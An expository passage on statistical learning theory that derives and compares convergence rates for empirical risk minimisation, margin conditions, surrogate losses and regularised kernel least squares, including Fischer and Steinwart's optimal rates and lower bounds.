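The gain over Theorem C* is largest for infinite-dimensional classes. Let H be a ball in a Sobolev space of order t > d/2, for which log N(H, η) grows like η^(−d/t). Theorem C* covers H at a radius proportional to ε, so it requires n to be of order ε^(−1−d/t) at a fixed confidence level. Solving for ε gives a sample error of order

n^(−t/(t+d)).

Theorem C* needs such a fine covering because it allows for the worst case, in which replacing f by a function g at distance η changes every squared loss by 2Mη. The actual change is the average of (f − g)(f + g − 2y). When f and g are both close to f*, most of this is −2(f − g) times the noise in y, and the noise averages to nearly zero over the sample. What remains is quadratic in the distances. If f* is in H, a function at L2 distance √ε from f* has an excess risk of only ε, so √ε is the natural covering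 scale. At that scale the logarithm of the covering number is of order ε^(−d/(2t)). Balancing it against nε gives

ε of order n^(−2t/(2t+d)).

Suppose d = t and the constants are 1. At ε = 0.0001, the fine covering has log N = 10,000, and the coarse one has log N = 100.

A rigorous proof also has to control the differences between functions and their centres. Dudley's entropy integral does this when we stop it at radius ρ. It gives a local complexity of order

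n^(−1/2) ∫₀^ρ η^(−d/(2t)) dη,

which is proportional to n^(−1/2) ρ^(1−d/(2t)). Setting this equal to ρ² gives ρₙ² of order n^(−2t/(2t+d)), as before. Van der Laan carries out this calculation for bounded least squares over a convex class, where f* need not belong to H.

| | Theorem C | Theorem C* | Localisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General exponent | t/(2t+d) | t/(t+d) | 2t/(2t+d) |
| d = 1, t = 2: data needed to halve the error | 5.7 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |
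| d = 3, t = 2: data needed to halve the error | 11.3 times | 5.7 times | 3.4 times |

The algorithm is the same in all three columns, and only the proof differs.

### Classification and the margin condition

For two-class problems, the Bernstein condition depends on how noisy the labels are. Let the labels be 0 and 1, and let the loss be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The regression function f*(x) is now the probability of label 1 at x, and the best classifier g* predicts 1 wherever f*(x) ≥ 1/2. Predicting the other label at x raises the probability of a mistake there by |2f*(x) − 1|. The excess risk of a classifier g is therefore the average, over all inputs, of a function that equals |2f*(x) − 1| where g and g* disagree and 0 where they agree.

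Suppose g* is in H. The variance of the excess loss is at most the probability of disagreement, P(g ≠ g*), which can be large even when the excess risk is small. For example, if f*(x) = 0.51 everywhere, the classifier that always predicts 0 has an excess risk of 0.02, but its loss differs from that of g* on every example.

The margin condition, also called the Tsybakov condition, limits how often f* is close to 1/2. For some κ ≥ 0 and every u > 0,

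P(|2f*(x) − 1| ≤ u) ≤ Cu^κ.

Any disagreement happens either where |2f*(x) − 1| ≤ u or where each unit of disagreement costs more than u in excess risk. Hence

P(g ≠ g*) ≤ Cu^κ + r(g)/u.

Choosing u = r(g)^(1/(1+κ)) makes both terms of order r(g)^(κ/(1+κ)), which is the Bernstein condition with γ = κ/(1+κ). For a class of VC dimension V, the fixed point is then, up to logarithms,

(V/n)^((1+κ)/(2+κ)).

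If x is uniform on [0, 1] and f*(x) = x, then κ = 1 and the rate is n^(−2/3). If f*(x) stays away from 1/2, so that |2f*(x) − 1| ≥ h for some h > 0 and every x, the condition holds for every κ and the rate is n^(−1), even if there is some label noise at every x. With V/n = 0.001 and constants ignored, the bound is 0.032 for κ = 0, 0.01 for κ = 1 and 0.001 for arbitrarily large κ.

Mammen and Tsybakov proved the original results asymptotically, and Koltchinskii cites the wish to understand them better as a main motivation for the general theory. The argument depends on g* being in H. Otherwise, a classifier that differs greatly from the best one in H can have nearly the same risk, whatever κ is.

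### Surrogate losses

Minimising the number of training mistakes is intractable for many classes, so practical methods minimise a convex loss instead and then turn the fitted function into a classifier. Suppose f estimates f* by least squares, and g predicts 1 where f(x) ≥ 1/2. Wherever g and g* disagree, f(x) and f*(x) are on opposite sides of 1/2, so |2f*(x) − 1| ≤ 2|f(x) − f*(x)|. Averaging and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

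excess misclassification rate ≤ 2√S,

where S is the excess squared-loss risk of f. Any bound for regression therefore carries over to classification, but at half the exponent. A regression rate of n^(−4/5) becomes n^(−2/5).

The margin condition recovers part of the loss. Since the disagreement is confined to a region of probability P(g ≠ g*), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in fact gives the smaller bound 2√(S × P(g ≠ g*)). Inserting the bound on P(g ≠ g*) and solving for the excess misclassification rate shows that it is at most a constant times

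S^((1+κ)/(2+κ)).

For κ = 1 the power is 2/3. If |2f*(x) − 1| ≥ h everywhere, a direct calculation gives 4S/h. With S = 0.0001 and h = 1/2, this is 0.0008, whereas the general inequality gives 0.02. The direct calculation gives a smaller value because small errors in f do not change the classifier when f* is far from 1/2.

Logistic regression minimises the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the observed label. Pinsker's inequality implies that S is at most half the excess log-loss risk, so the excess misclassification rate is at most the square root of twice that excess risk. A small excess misclassification rate does not imply a small excess log-loss risk, because a classifier can make the fewest possible mistakes even when its probabilities are badly wrong.

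### Non-convex classes

If H is not convex and does not contain f*, squared loss need not satisfy the Bernstein condition. One example is a class of two constant functions, f = 1 and f = −1, where y is 1 or −1 with a mean m slightly above zero. The better function is f = 1, and the excess loss of f = −1 is (−1 − y)² − (1 − y)² = 4y. The excess risk of f = −1 is therefore 4m, which shrinks to zero with m, while the variance of its excess loss stays close to 16.

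Empirical risk minimisation chooses the wrong function when the average output in the sample is negative. For n = 10,000 and m = 0.01, this happens in about 16% of samples, and the average sample error is 0.0063. If m = 1/√n, the average sample error is of order n^(−1/2) at every sample size. If H also contained all the constants between −1 and 1, the minimiser would be the sample mean, whose average sample error is at most 1/n, or 0.0001. Its risk would also be close to 1, while both original functions have a risk near 2.

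No rule for choosing between the two original functions can improve on the n^(−1/2) rate, because a sample of size n is not enough to reliably distinguish m = 1/√n from m = −1/√n. To do better, an algorithm has to return a function outside the class, such as an average of the functions in it. Wu and Yang cite a lower bound by Mendelson showing that, without further assumptions, the uniform error rate of empirical risk minimisation cannot in general be faster than 1/√n.

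When m = 0, both functions minimise the risk and the true sample error is zero. Koltchinskii's basic bound is still of order n^(−1/2), because the diameter of the set of near-minimisers does not shrink. Koltchinskii notes that the bound is not tight when there are several minimisers and uses finer geometric quantities for that case.

### Classes too large for least squares

Convexity does not guarantee the best rate when the class is very large. Let q be its covering exponent in L2, so that log N(H, η) grows like η^(−q). Under Gaussian noise and mild conditions, the minimax rate is ρ², where ρ solves log N(H, ρ) = nρ². This gives

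n^(−2/(2+q)).

For q < 2, localisation gives least squares the same exponent. For q > 2, the entropy integral diverges at zero, and the proof has to stop it at some radius a and bound the remainder by a constant times a. The total is of order

a + n^(−1/2) a^(1−q/2),

which is smallest when a is of order n^(−1/q). The resulting bound, n^(−1/q), is slower than the minimax rate. Sobolev balls of order t > d/2 have q = d/t < 2, so they are never in this range.

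Birgé and Massart constructed a class in 1993 on which least squares misses the minimax rate, so the slower upper bound is not always due to a weak proof. Convex regression, where H consists of convex functions and q = d/2, is a natural example. For one input, *Global risk bounds and adaptation in univariate convex regression* (2013) shows that least squares attains the best rate, n^(−4/5), up to logarithms. For d ≥ 5, *Convex Regression in Multidimensions* (Kur, Gao and colleagues, 2020) proves for several families of convex functions that the risk of least squares is of order n^(−2/d), up to logarithms, whereas the minimax rate is n^(−4/(d+4)). With ten inputs, halving the risk therefore takes about 32 times as much data with least squares and about 11 times as much with an optimal method. *An Efficient Minimax Optimal Estimator For Multivariate Convex Regression* (2022) provides such a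 method, with a running time polynomial in n for fixed d.

The size of a class does not by itself determine whether empirical risk minimisation is optimal. *Optimality of Maximum Likelihood for Log-Concave Density Estimation and Bounded Convex Regression* (2019) proves that maximum likelihood is optimal for estimating log-concave densities in four or more dimensions, although the entropy integral diverges there too. No general criterion for optimality is known for classes this large.

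One might blame the failure on overfitting, which would make fₙ vary too much between samples. Kur, Putterman and Rakhlin (2023), in *On the Variance, Admissibility, and Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization*, show that for convex classes the cause is bias. Their simplest proof treats the inputs as fixed, measures distance on those inputs and assumes Gaussian noise of variance 1:

1. The fitted values are the projection of the outputs onto a convex set. Projection never increases distances, so a small change in the noise changes the fit by no more than that. It follows that the distance from fₙ to any fixed function is within 2ρ of its mean, except with probability 2 exp(−2nρ²).
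2. Cover H with N balls of the minimax radius ρ, for which log N = nρ². At least one ball contains fₙ with probability 1/N = exp(−nρ²) or more.
3. For large nρ², this probability exceeds the failure probability in step 1. In some samples, therefore, fₙ is within ρ of that ball's centre and also within 2ρ of its mean distance from the centre. The mean distance is a fixed number, so it is at most 3ρ.

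The fit is thus nearly always within a constant times ρ of one fixed function, and its variance is at most a constant times the minimax rate ρ². Any excess over that rate must therefore come from the bias, which the argument does not bound because it does not show that the fixed function is near f*. For random inputs, Kur and colleagues need extra assumptions, roughly that distances between functions on the sample match their distances under the distribution.

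A penalty that only reduces variance would therefore not fix least squares on these classes, and Kur and colleagues suggest looking for efficient ways to remove the bias. They also give a new proof of a theorem by Chatterjee that limits how bad least squares can be. If the inputs are fixed and the class is convex, then for every competing estimator the class contains some f* on which the average error of least squares is at most a constant times the competitor's. An earlier proof gave a constant of about 165,000, and theirs reduces it to the order of 1,000.

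## Regularised least squares: assembling a complete bound

Wu, Ying and Zhou (2006), in *Learning Rates of Least-Square Regularized Regression*, prove a rate for the penalised minimiser f̂ with little more than Bernstein's inequality and covering numbers. They start from the split through f_λ,

R(f̂) − R(f*) + λ‖f̂‖² ≤ S + D(λ),

and bound the two parts of the sample error S separately. The version below follows their argument with simplified constants. It makes four assumptions:

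- Outputs satisfy |y| ≤ M.
- The kernel satisfies k(x, x) ≤ 1, so |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ for every f in H.
- The regularisation error satisfies D(λ) ≤ Cλ^β for some β between 0 and 1.
- The unit ball H₁ of the RKHS satisfies log N(H₁, η) ≤ Cη^(−q), where distance is the largest difference between two functions.

### The fluctuation at f_λ

After recentring, this part of S is the deviation of one average, that of the excess loss

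(f_λ(x) − y)² − (f*(x) − y)² = (f_λ(x) − f*(x))(f_λ(x) + f*(x) − 2y).

Since λ‖f_λ‖² ≤ D(λ), no value of f_λ exceeds √(D(λ)/λ). Both factors on the right are therefore at most A = √(D(λ)/λ) + 3M. The mean square of the first factor is the excess risk of f_λ, which is at most D(λ), so the variance of the excess loss is at most A²D(λ). By Bernstein's inequality, the deviation is then at most

A√(2D(λ) log(1/δ)/n) + 4A² log(1/δ)/(3n)

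with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term is at most D(λ)/2 + A² log(1/δ)/n, because √(uv) ≤ (u + v)/2. As A² is at most 2D(λ)/λ + 18M², the whole deviation is at most a constant times log(2/δ)[D(λ) + M²/n], provided that λ ≥ 1/n. The random error at f_λ thus adds little to the D(λ) already in the bound.

### The fluctuation at the minimiser

Suppose for now that f̂ lies in the ball of radius R ≥ M. For any f in this ball, the same factorisation bounds the variance of the excess loss by (R + 3M)² times the excess risk of f. This is the Bernstein condition with γ = 1, but its constant grows like R². The bound does not require convexity, because we compare f with f* itself.

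The ratio argument behind Cucker and Smale's Theorem C* now applies. With probability at least

1 − N(H₁, ε/(CR²)) exp(−nε/(CR²)),

the deviation of every f in the ball is at most half its excess risk plus ε. Writing ε = R²w removes R from this probability. The exponential outweighs the covering number once w is a large enough multiple of n^(−1/(1+q)), since w^(−q) and nw are of the same order there. We can move the half of the excess risk to the left-hand side and combine everything into one inequality. If f̂ lies in the ball of radius R, then

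R(f̂) − R(f*) + λ‖f̂‖² ≤ K[R² n^(−1/(1+q)) + D(λ)],

where K is a constant times log(2/δ).

The obstacle is that nobody knows in advance which ball contains f̂. The only certain bound is the earlier one, ‖f̂‖ ≤ M/√λ. With this radius, the right-hand side is of order n^(−1/(1+q))/λ + λ^β. The two terms balance at λ = n^(−1/((1+β)(1+q))), and the learning rate is

n^(−β/((1+β)(1+q))).

For a very smooth kernel, q is close to zero, but the exponent is only about 1/2 even when the target f* is in the RKHS H. This is because the bound uses the radius M/√λ, which grows without limit as λ shrinks, although the norm of f_λ never exceeds ‖f*‖ in this case.

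### Shrinking the ball

The left-hand side of the inequality also contains λ‖f̂‖², which the crude argument throws away. Dividing by λ gives

‖f̂‖² ≤ K[R² n^(−1/(1+q))/λ + D(λ)/λ].

If λ is sufficiently larger than n^(−1/(1+q)), the first term is smaller than R². So f̂ lies in a smaller ball than the one we started with, and we can apply the inequality again there. Wu, Ying and Zhou repeat this until the radius is of the same order as √(D(λ)/λ) or M, whichever is larger. Inserting that radius into the inequality gives

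R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ C[D(λ) + n^(−1/(1+q))].

With λ slightly above n^(−1/(1+q)), the exponent is nearly β/(1+q). The iteration has multiplied the exponent by 1 + β without changing the algorithm.

For an infinitely differentiable kernel and a target in the RKHS, q can be arbitrarily small and β = 1, so the exponent is 1 − ε for any ε > 0. With ε = 0.1, λ = n^(−0.9) and q treated as zero, the first radius is of order n^(0.45). Each round divides it by n^(0.05), so nine rounds reduce it to a constant. With n = 10,000, M = ‖f*‖ = 1 and constants ignored, the iteration goes as follows.

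| Round | Radius before | Bound on excess risk | Radius after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63 | 0.40 | 40 |
| 3 | 25 | 0.063 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.010 | 6.3 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 0.0016 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 0.00025 | 1.0 |

The crude argument at its own best value, λ = n^(−1/2), gives 0.01.

Each round proves a bound on a different ball, and each bound can fail on a different set of samples. The radii depend only on n, λ and the constants, so we can fix all nine balls before seeing the data and use a union bound. Including the bound at f_λ, there are ten bounds, and we allow each a failure probability of δ/10. This replaces log(2/δ) with log(20/δ), which at δ = 0.05 is a modest increase from 3.7 to 6.0.

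The constant K is a bigger problem. Each round multiplies R² by Kn^(−0.1), so the ball shrinks only if n > K¹⁰. With K = 10, that means more than ten billion examples, and a constant like the 288 in Theorem C* would require far more. With a larger λ, λ = 4K n^(−1/(1+q)), the first term halves the radius in every round, whatever n is. About ½ log₂ n rounds are then enough, or about ten for a million examples. This choice removes the ε from the exponent, but it introduces a factor of order log log n and multiplies the bound on D(λ) by (4K)^β.

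### Clipping the predictions

The iterated exponent is still not the best, mainly because the deviation over a ball grows like R². Mendelson and Neeman (2010), in *Regularization in Kernel Learning*, trace one factor of R to the slope of the squared loss, which is steep where predictions are large. The other factor comes from the size of the ball, which earlier researchers assumed to grow linearly in R.

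Clipping the predictions after training removes the first factor. Clipping replaces any prediction above M by M and any below −M by −M, which never increases the loss because every true output lies between −M and M. *Optimal Rates for Regularized Least Squares Regression* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2009) analyses the clipped predictor, whose squared loss is at most 4M² and whose excess loss has variance at most 16M² times its excess risk, however large the norm of f̂ is.

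The norm now matters only through the complexity of the class, and localisation can take care of that without any iteration. Consider all functions whose clipped excess risk plus penalty is at most r. Their norms are at most √(r/λ), and their clipped versions are within √r of f* in L2. If the capacity exponent is p, the local complexity of this set is of order

n^(−1/2) (r/λ)^(p/2) r^((1−p)/2) = √(r/(nλ^p)).

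Setting this equal to r gives r = 1/(nλ^p). The radius shrinks together with r, so one fixed-point equation does the work of all the rounds. Steinwart and colleagues' theorem has the form this calculation suggests. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk of the clipped predictor is at most

9D(λ) + C log(3/δ)/(nλ^p).

Choosing λ = n^(−1/(β+p)) gives the rate n^(−β/(β+p)).

When β + p < 1, this λ is smaller than 1/n, which the earlier bound at f_λ did not allow. The proof does not clip f_λ, whose values might be as large as √(D(λ)/λ). Steinwart and colleagues therefore assume that every f in H satisfies

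max |f(x)| ≤ C‖f‖^p ‖f‖₂^(1−p),

so that a function with a small L2 norm cannot have a very high peak. Sobolev spaces satisfy this when the input density is bounded above and away from zero. In general the condition can fail, even for infinitely differentiable kernels. Without it, their inequality still gives n^(−β) when β + p < 1. At β = 1/2 and p = 1/4, that is n^(−1/2) instead of n^(−2/3).

There is also a matching lower bound, so under the same conditions no algorithm can have a better exponent over the whole class of targets. For a Sobolev kernel of order t and a target of smoothness s between d/2 and t, the rate is n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

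### A penalty weaker than the squared norm

Mendelson and Neeman instead leave the predictions alone and change the penalty. Their starting point is that a ball's complexity near its best function grows slowly with the radius. Localisation at distance ρ caps the ball's extent R√μᵢ along each eigenfunction, so enlarging R has an effect only in the directions where R√μᵢ is still below ρ. The local complexity is of order

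n^(−1/2) R^p ρ^(1−p),

and setting it equal to ρ² gives

ρ² = R^(2p/(1+p)) n^(−1/(1+p)).

This calculation leaves out the slope of the loss, and most of the paper's technical work is to show that the slope contributes only logarithmic factors. The penalty then needs to grow only like ‖f‖^(2p/(1+p)). For p = 1/4 the exponent is 0.4, so when the norm rises from 1 to 100, this penalty rises by a factor of about 6, while the squared norm rises by a factor of 10,000.

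To get a rate, we add the approximation error of the ball, which is of order R^(−2β/(1−β)) for β < 1. Choosing the best R gives the rate n^(−β/(β+p)) up to logarithmic factors, with the same exponent as for clipping. Mendelson and Neeman assume that the eigenfunctions have a common bound, or at least that they do not grow too fast as the eigenvalues shrink.

The table compares exponents for a Sobolev kernel of order t = 2 with d = 1, so that q = 1/2 and p = 1/4. The third row gives Mendelson and Neeman's result for the ordinary squared norm, which uses local complexities but keeps the factor R².

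| Argument | General exponent | s = 2 (β = 1) | s = 1 (β = 1/2) | Data needed to halve the bound, s = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crude radius | β/((1+β)(1+q)) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 23 times |
| Iterated radius | β/(1+q) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 8 times |
| Local complexity, factor R² | β/(1+p) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 5.7 times |
| Clipping, or the weaker penalty | β/(β+p) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 2.8 times |

When the target is in the RKHS, the last two rows agree because the relevant radius stays constant as n grows. For rougher targets, the radius has to grow with n, and the factor R² loosens the bound.

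Mendelson and Neeman concluded that the squared norm over-regularises when n is large. Steinwart and colleagues' result suggests that this conclusion reflects a weakness of the older proofs. With clipping, they obtain the same rate for the penalty λ‖f‖^ν for every power ν ≥ 1, including the usual ν = 2, as long as λ is chosen to suit ν. They point out that for a given sample, changing ν does not change the set of possible fits, since each fit at one power can be obtained at another with a different λ. This favours the squared norm in practice, because it leads to linear equations. The weaker penalty uses the power 2p/(1+p), which is below 1, so it is not convex, and using it requires knowing p. Its advantage is that its multiplier, n^(−1/(1+p)) up to logarithms, does not depend on the unknown β.

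### Other convex losses

The split through f_λ holds for any loss, and the bounds on S require only a limit on the slope of the loss and a Bernstein condition. The method therefore extends to problems that do not reduce to solving linear equations. The main example is quantile regression, whose pinball loss penalises overestimates and underestimates at different rates. For the 90th percentile of y given x, it penalises a prediction that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount.

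Christmann and Zhou carry out the radius iteration without clipping for convex losses with bounded slope. Because the slope does not grow with R, the deviation over a ball grows like R instead of R². Each round then replaces R with a multiple of √R, which halves the excess in the exponent. For ε = 0.1 they need four rounds, compared with nine for least squares.

The Bernstein condition is harder to establish. The pinball loss is piecewise linear, so the curvature of the risk must come from the distribution of the outputs. Suppose the density of y given x is at least b(x) near the target quantile, and that b(x)^(−u) has a finite average over the inputs. Then the Bernstein condition holds with γ = u/(u+1). A density bounded away from zero near the quantile corresponds to u = ∞ and γ = 1.

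For infinitely differentiable kernels and a target in the RKHS, Christmann and Zhou obtain an exponent just below 2(u+1)/(3(u+2)), which is never more than 2/3. This seems too pessimistic. They bound D(λ) by a term of order √λ, but for such a target D(λ) is at most λ‖f*‖². With this bound and λ = n^(−(u+1)/(u+2)), their argument gives an exponent close to (u+1)/(u+2), which approaches 1 for large u. The clipped analysis in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss* (2011) gives the same exponent in this case.

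Some losses have enough curvature that they need no condition on the density. One example is the expectile loss, which weights squared errors differently on the two sides of the prediction. *Learning Rates for Kernel-Based Expectile Regression* (2017) uses clipping and Gaussian kernels of shrinking width to obtain the rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)) up to logarithmic factors, as for least squares.

*Learning Rates of Regression with q-norm Loss and Threshold* (Hu and Yao, 2017) treats the losses |y − f(x)|^ν for ν > 1, again with clipped predictions. It also allows a threshold below which errors incur zero loss, which tends to make the solution depend on fewer training points. The threshold adds at most a constant multiple of itself to the excess risk, so it doesn't worsen the rate if it shrinks as fast as the rest of the bound.

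For squared loss (ν = 2), however, Hu and Yao's general theorem can give a weak bound. When the kernel is smooth, the target is in the RKHS and the noise density is bounded away from zero near f*, their bound on the squared L2 distance is of order n^(−1/2), while Wu, Ying and Zhou get nearly n^(−1). Hu and Yao's rate is slower because they derive the Bernstein condition from the concentration of outputs near f*, although the condition holds for squared loss without such concentration.

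### Targets smoother than the RKHS requires

All these bounds contain D(λ), which cannot fall faster than λ. With clipping, balancing λ against 1/(nλ^p) gives a rate of n^(−1/(1+p)) at best, so a target with β = 2 gets no better rate than one with β = 1. For p = 1/4, the exponent stays at 0.8. Mendelson and Neeman note that Caponnetto and De Vito had already proved faster rates for such targets. Caponnetto and De Vito's operator-based proof, like Fischer and Steinwart's, avoids this limit, and the exponent at β = 2 is 8/9.

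## The integral-operator method and the best exponents for kernel regression

Regularised least squares in an RKHS, also known as kernel ridge regression, has an explicit solution, which the proofs so far did not use. Using this solution, we can compare f̂ with f_λ directly, without first working out which ball contains f̂. Smale and Zhou developed this approach in 2007, as did Caponnetto and De Vito, who used it to find the best exponents for targets inside the RKHS.

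### A formula in place of a uniform bound

The empirical version of the integral operator L replaces the average over the input distribution with an average over the training inputs:

(Lₙg)(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) g(xᵢ).

Let hₙ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ k(·, xᵢ). Setting the derivative of the penalised empirical risk to zero gives Lₙf + λf = hₙ, and so

f̂ = (Lₙ + λ)⁻¹ hₙ.

Li, Zhang and Lin (2024), in *On the Saturation Effect of Kernel Ridge Regression*, credit this form to Caponnetto and De Vito. For the true distribution, L takes the place of Lₙ and Lf* takes the place of hₙ, which gives f_λ = (L + λ)⁻¹Lf*. Subtracting one equation from the other and rearranging leads to

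f̂ − f_λ = (Lₙ + λ)⁻¹ [(1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ − E[ξ]], where ξᵢ = (yᵢ − f_λ(xᵢ)) k(·, xᵢ).

The bracket is the deviation of an average of n independent random functions from its mean. It involves f_λ, which does not depend on the sample, so a version of Bernstein's inequality for Hilbert spaces bounds it without a supremum over a class of functions.

The inverse of Lₙ + λ is also random. Fischer and Steinwart compare it with the inverse of L + λ through the relative difference

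Z = (L + λ)^(−1/2) (L − Lₙ) (L + λ)^(−1/2).

If the norm of Z is at most 2/3, then the norm of (1 − Z)⁻¹ is at most 1 + 2/3 + (2/3)² + … = 3, so replacing Lₙ by L increases the bound by at most a factor of 3. A concentration inequality for random operators shows that Z is this small with high probability once n is large enough. The comparison is relative to L + λ, so the sample need not give accurate estimates of eigenvalues far below λ.

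### The effective dimension

How large the bracket is depends on the leverage of the inputs. At a point x, the leverage is

Σᵢ [μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ)] eᵢ(x)²,

which measures how strongly an observation at x can pull the fit. Its average over the inputs is the effective dimension:

N(λ) = Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ).

An eigenvalue much larger than λ adds almost 1 to this sum, and one much smaller than λ adds almost nothing. N(λ) is therefore a soft count of the directions that the penalty barely shrinks. If the noise variance is σ², the noise contributes at most about σ²N(λ)/n to the average excess risk. The sample error in the earlier example with k bins was σ²k/n, so N(λ) corresponds to the number of parameters in ordinary least squares.

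If μᵢ = i^(−1/p), about λ^(−p) eigenvalues exceed λ, and each adds between 1/2 and 1 to N(λ). The others add at most the sum of μᵢ/λ over i > λ^(−p), which is about λ^(−p) p/(1 − p), so N(λ) lies roughly between λ^(−p)/2 and λ^(−p)/(1 − p). Wang (2026), in *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions*, obtains the same order by comparing the sum with an integral.

The balance is now short. For β up to 2, the squared distance from f_λ to f* is at most a constant times λ^β, and the variance is of order λ^(−p)/n. The two are equal when

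λ = n^(−1/(β+p)),

and the excess risk is then of order n^(−β/(β+p)).

For the kernel min(x, x′) with uniform inputs, the effective dimension has a closed form that is very close to 1/(2√λ) for small λ. Let the target again be the constant f* = 1. Its squared distance from f_λ is about √λ/2. Let σ² = 0.25 and n = 10,000.

| λ | Squared distance from f_λ to f* | N(λ) | σ²N(λ)/n | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
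| 0.01 | 0.050 | 5 | 0.0001 | 0.050 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0050 | 50 | 0.0013 | 0.0063 |
| 0.000025 | 0.0025 | 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0005 | 500 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

The best value is λ = σ²/n, and the sum is then σ/√n. This agrees with the general formula, because β is 1/2 for this target (up to a logarithm) and p = 1/2. With four times the data, the best λ is four times smaller, the effective dimension doubles to 200, and the error halves.

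### Fischer and Steinwart's theorem

The rate n^(−β/(β+p)) already appeared in the analysis of clipped predictions. Fischer and Steinwart prove it without clipping, under four assumptions:

- The eigenvalues satisfy μᵢ ≤ Ci^(−1/p).
- The target satisfies the source condition with exponent β, where 0 < β ≤ 2.
- For every whole number m ≥ 2 and almost every x, the mean of |y − f*(x)|^m at x is at most ½ m! σ² K^(m−2). Gaussian noise and bounded noise both satisfy this.
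- The kernel has the embedding property with index α: for almost every x, Σᵢ μᵢ^α eᵢ(x)² ≤ A².

They also assume that f* is bounded, which follows from the other conditions if β ≥ α.

Under the embedding property, every input has leverage at most A²λ^(−α). Every bounded kernel has the property with α = 1. Averaging the sum over x shows that Σᵢ μᵢ^α must be finite, so α cannot be smaller than p. If the eigenfunctions have a common bound, as they do for min(x, x′), every α above p works. The same holds for Sobolev kernels when the input density is bounded above and away from zero, because a function with more than d/2 derivatives is bounded.

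Under these conditions, the following holds for every τ ≥ 1 and all sufficiently large n. With probability at least 1 − 4e^(−τ), the excess risk is at most a constant times

- τ² n^(−β/(β+p)), if β + p > α and λ = n^(−1/(β+p));
- τ² (logʳ n / n)^(β/α), if β + p ≤ α and λ = (logʳ n / n)^(1/α), for any fixed r > 1.

Apart from the logarithm, both cases have the exponent β/max(β + p, α). The maximum arises because replacing Lₙ by L requires n to be at least of order λ^(−α), up to a logarithm, so that no single input dominates the empirical operator. The λ that balances bias and variance meets this requirement only if β + p > α. Otherwise λ must stay near n^(−1/α), and the bias λ^β gives the exponent β/α.

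Earlier operator-based results effectively used α = 1, which confined λ to values above 1/n. This restriction worsened the rates most for very smooth kernels. For example, with d = 1, a target of smoothness s = 1 and a Sobolev kernel of order t = 4, we have β = 1/4 and p = 1/8. The exponent is then 1/4 with α = 1, but 2/3 with α just above 1/8. Halving the bound therefore requires 16 times as much data in the first case and 2.8 times as much in the second.

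Setting τ = log(4/δ) gives confidence 1 − δ. At δ = 0.05, τ² is about 19, and the finite-sample bound behind the theorem has a further factor of 576. In the example with λ = 0.000025, the noise term of that bound is about 28, whereas always predicting zero has an excess risk of only 1.

The closed form is specific to squared loss, but *Generalized nonparametric regression in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2026) gives the same rate for a range of other losses when β ≤ 1 and the embedding index is below β. It also covers a kernel on the sphere whose eigenvalues decay exponentially. For this kernel, the effective dimension grows only like a power of log(1/λ), and the rate is (log n)^(d−1)/n even for targets outside the RKHS.

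### Derivatives and single points

The operator method can also bound the error in stronger norms. For γ between 0 and 1, define the γ-norm of f = Σᵢ bᵢeᵢ by

‖f‖_γ² = Σᵢ bᵢ²/μᵢ^γ.

The γ-norm is the L2 norm for γ = 0 and the RKHS norm for γ = 1. If γ < β, Fischer and Steinwart's theorem gives the exponent (β − γ)/max(β + p, α) for the squared error in this norm. The choice of λ is the same as before, so one fit satisfies all these bounds at once.

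For a Sobolev kernel of higher order than s, the γ-norms measure the error in the function and its derivatives. When the first r derivatives are included, the squared error has the exponent 2(s − r)/(2s + d). With s = 2 and d = 1, this is 4/5 for the function alone and 2/5 with the first derivative included. Halving the squared error therefore takes about 2.4 times the data in the first case and 5.7 times in the second.

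Setting γ = α bounds the largest error at any input (ignoring sets of probability zero), since the embedding property implies |f(x)| ≤ A‖f‖_α. This bound applies to individual predictions, unlike a bound on the excess risk. For the same s and d, the square of the largest error falls almost like n^(−3/5). Fischer and Steinwart were the first to prove such a rate for targets outside the RKHS. *Optimal Confidence Band for Kernel Gradient Flow Estimator* (2026) uses such rates to construct a band that contains the whole regression function with a chosen probability and whose width shrinks at nearly the best possible rate.

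### Many targets that no algorithm can tell apart

To show that no algorithm can have a better exponent in the L2 norm, Fischer and Steinwart construct a large set of targets that are far apart in L2 but produce nearly the same data.

1. Take m eigenfunctions, with indices from m + 1 to 2m. For each string of m binary digits, form a target by adding up the eigenfunctions whose digit is 1, each multiplied by √(32ε/m).
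2. Keep only strings that differ from one another in at least m/8 places. A standard counting result shows that at least 2^(m/8) strings can remain. The squared distance between any two of their targets is then at least 4ε, so a predictor with excess risk below ε is closest to the true target and identifies it.
3. Choose m as large as the source condition allows. The source sum of each target is of order εm^(β/p), so m can be of order ε^(−p/β).
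4. Add Gaussian noise of variance σ². The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how well the data can distinguish two distributions, and for n pairs it equals n/(2σ²) times the squared distance between the targets. Here it is at most 16nε/σ².

Identifying one of 2^(m/8) targets requires a divergence of at least order m. If nε is much smaller than ε^(−p/β), every algorithm has some target that it is likely to misidentify. The two quantities are equal when ε is of order n^(−β/(β+p)), which matches the upper rate. This argument requires the eigenvalues to decay exactly like i^(−1/p), since faster decay would give a smaller space that is easier to learn.

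The hard targets change with n, because m grows. The result therefore limits what an algorithm can guarantee over the whole class, but some fixed targets can be much easier to learn.

### Targets rougher than the embedding index

Fischer and Steinwart's upper bound assumes a bounded f*, so their lower bound has to use bounded targets too. The embedding property keeps the targets above bounded if εm^(α/p) stays bounded. For β < α, this condition requires a smaller m, which gives the lower bound the exponent α/(α + p). The upper and lower rates therefore met for β ≥ α but not for β < α. In one dimension with s = 1/4 and a kernel of order 1, the upper rate was n^(−1/3) and the lower rate almost n^(−1/2). Fischer and Steinwart called the optimal rate for β < α "an outstanding problem for several decades". They added that proving the upper rate without assuming a bounded f* would settle the range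 β > α − p.

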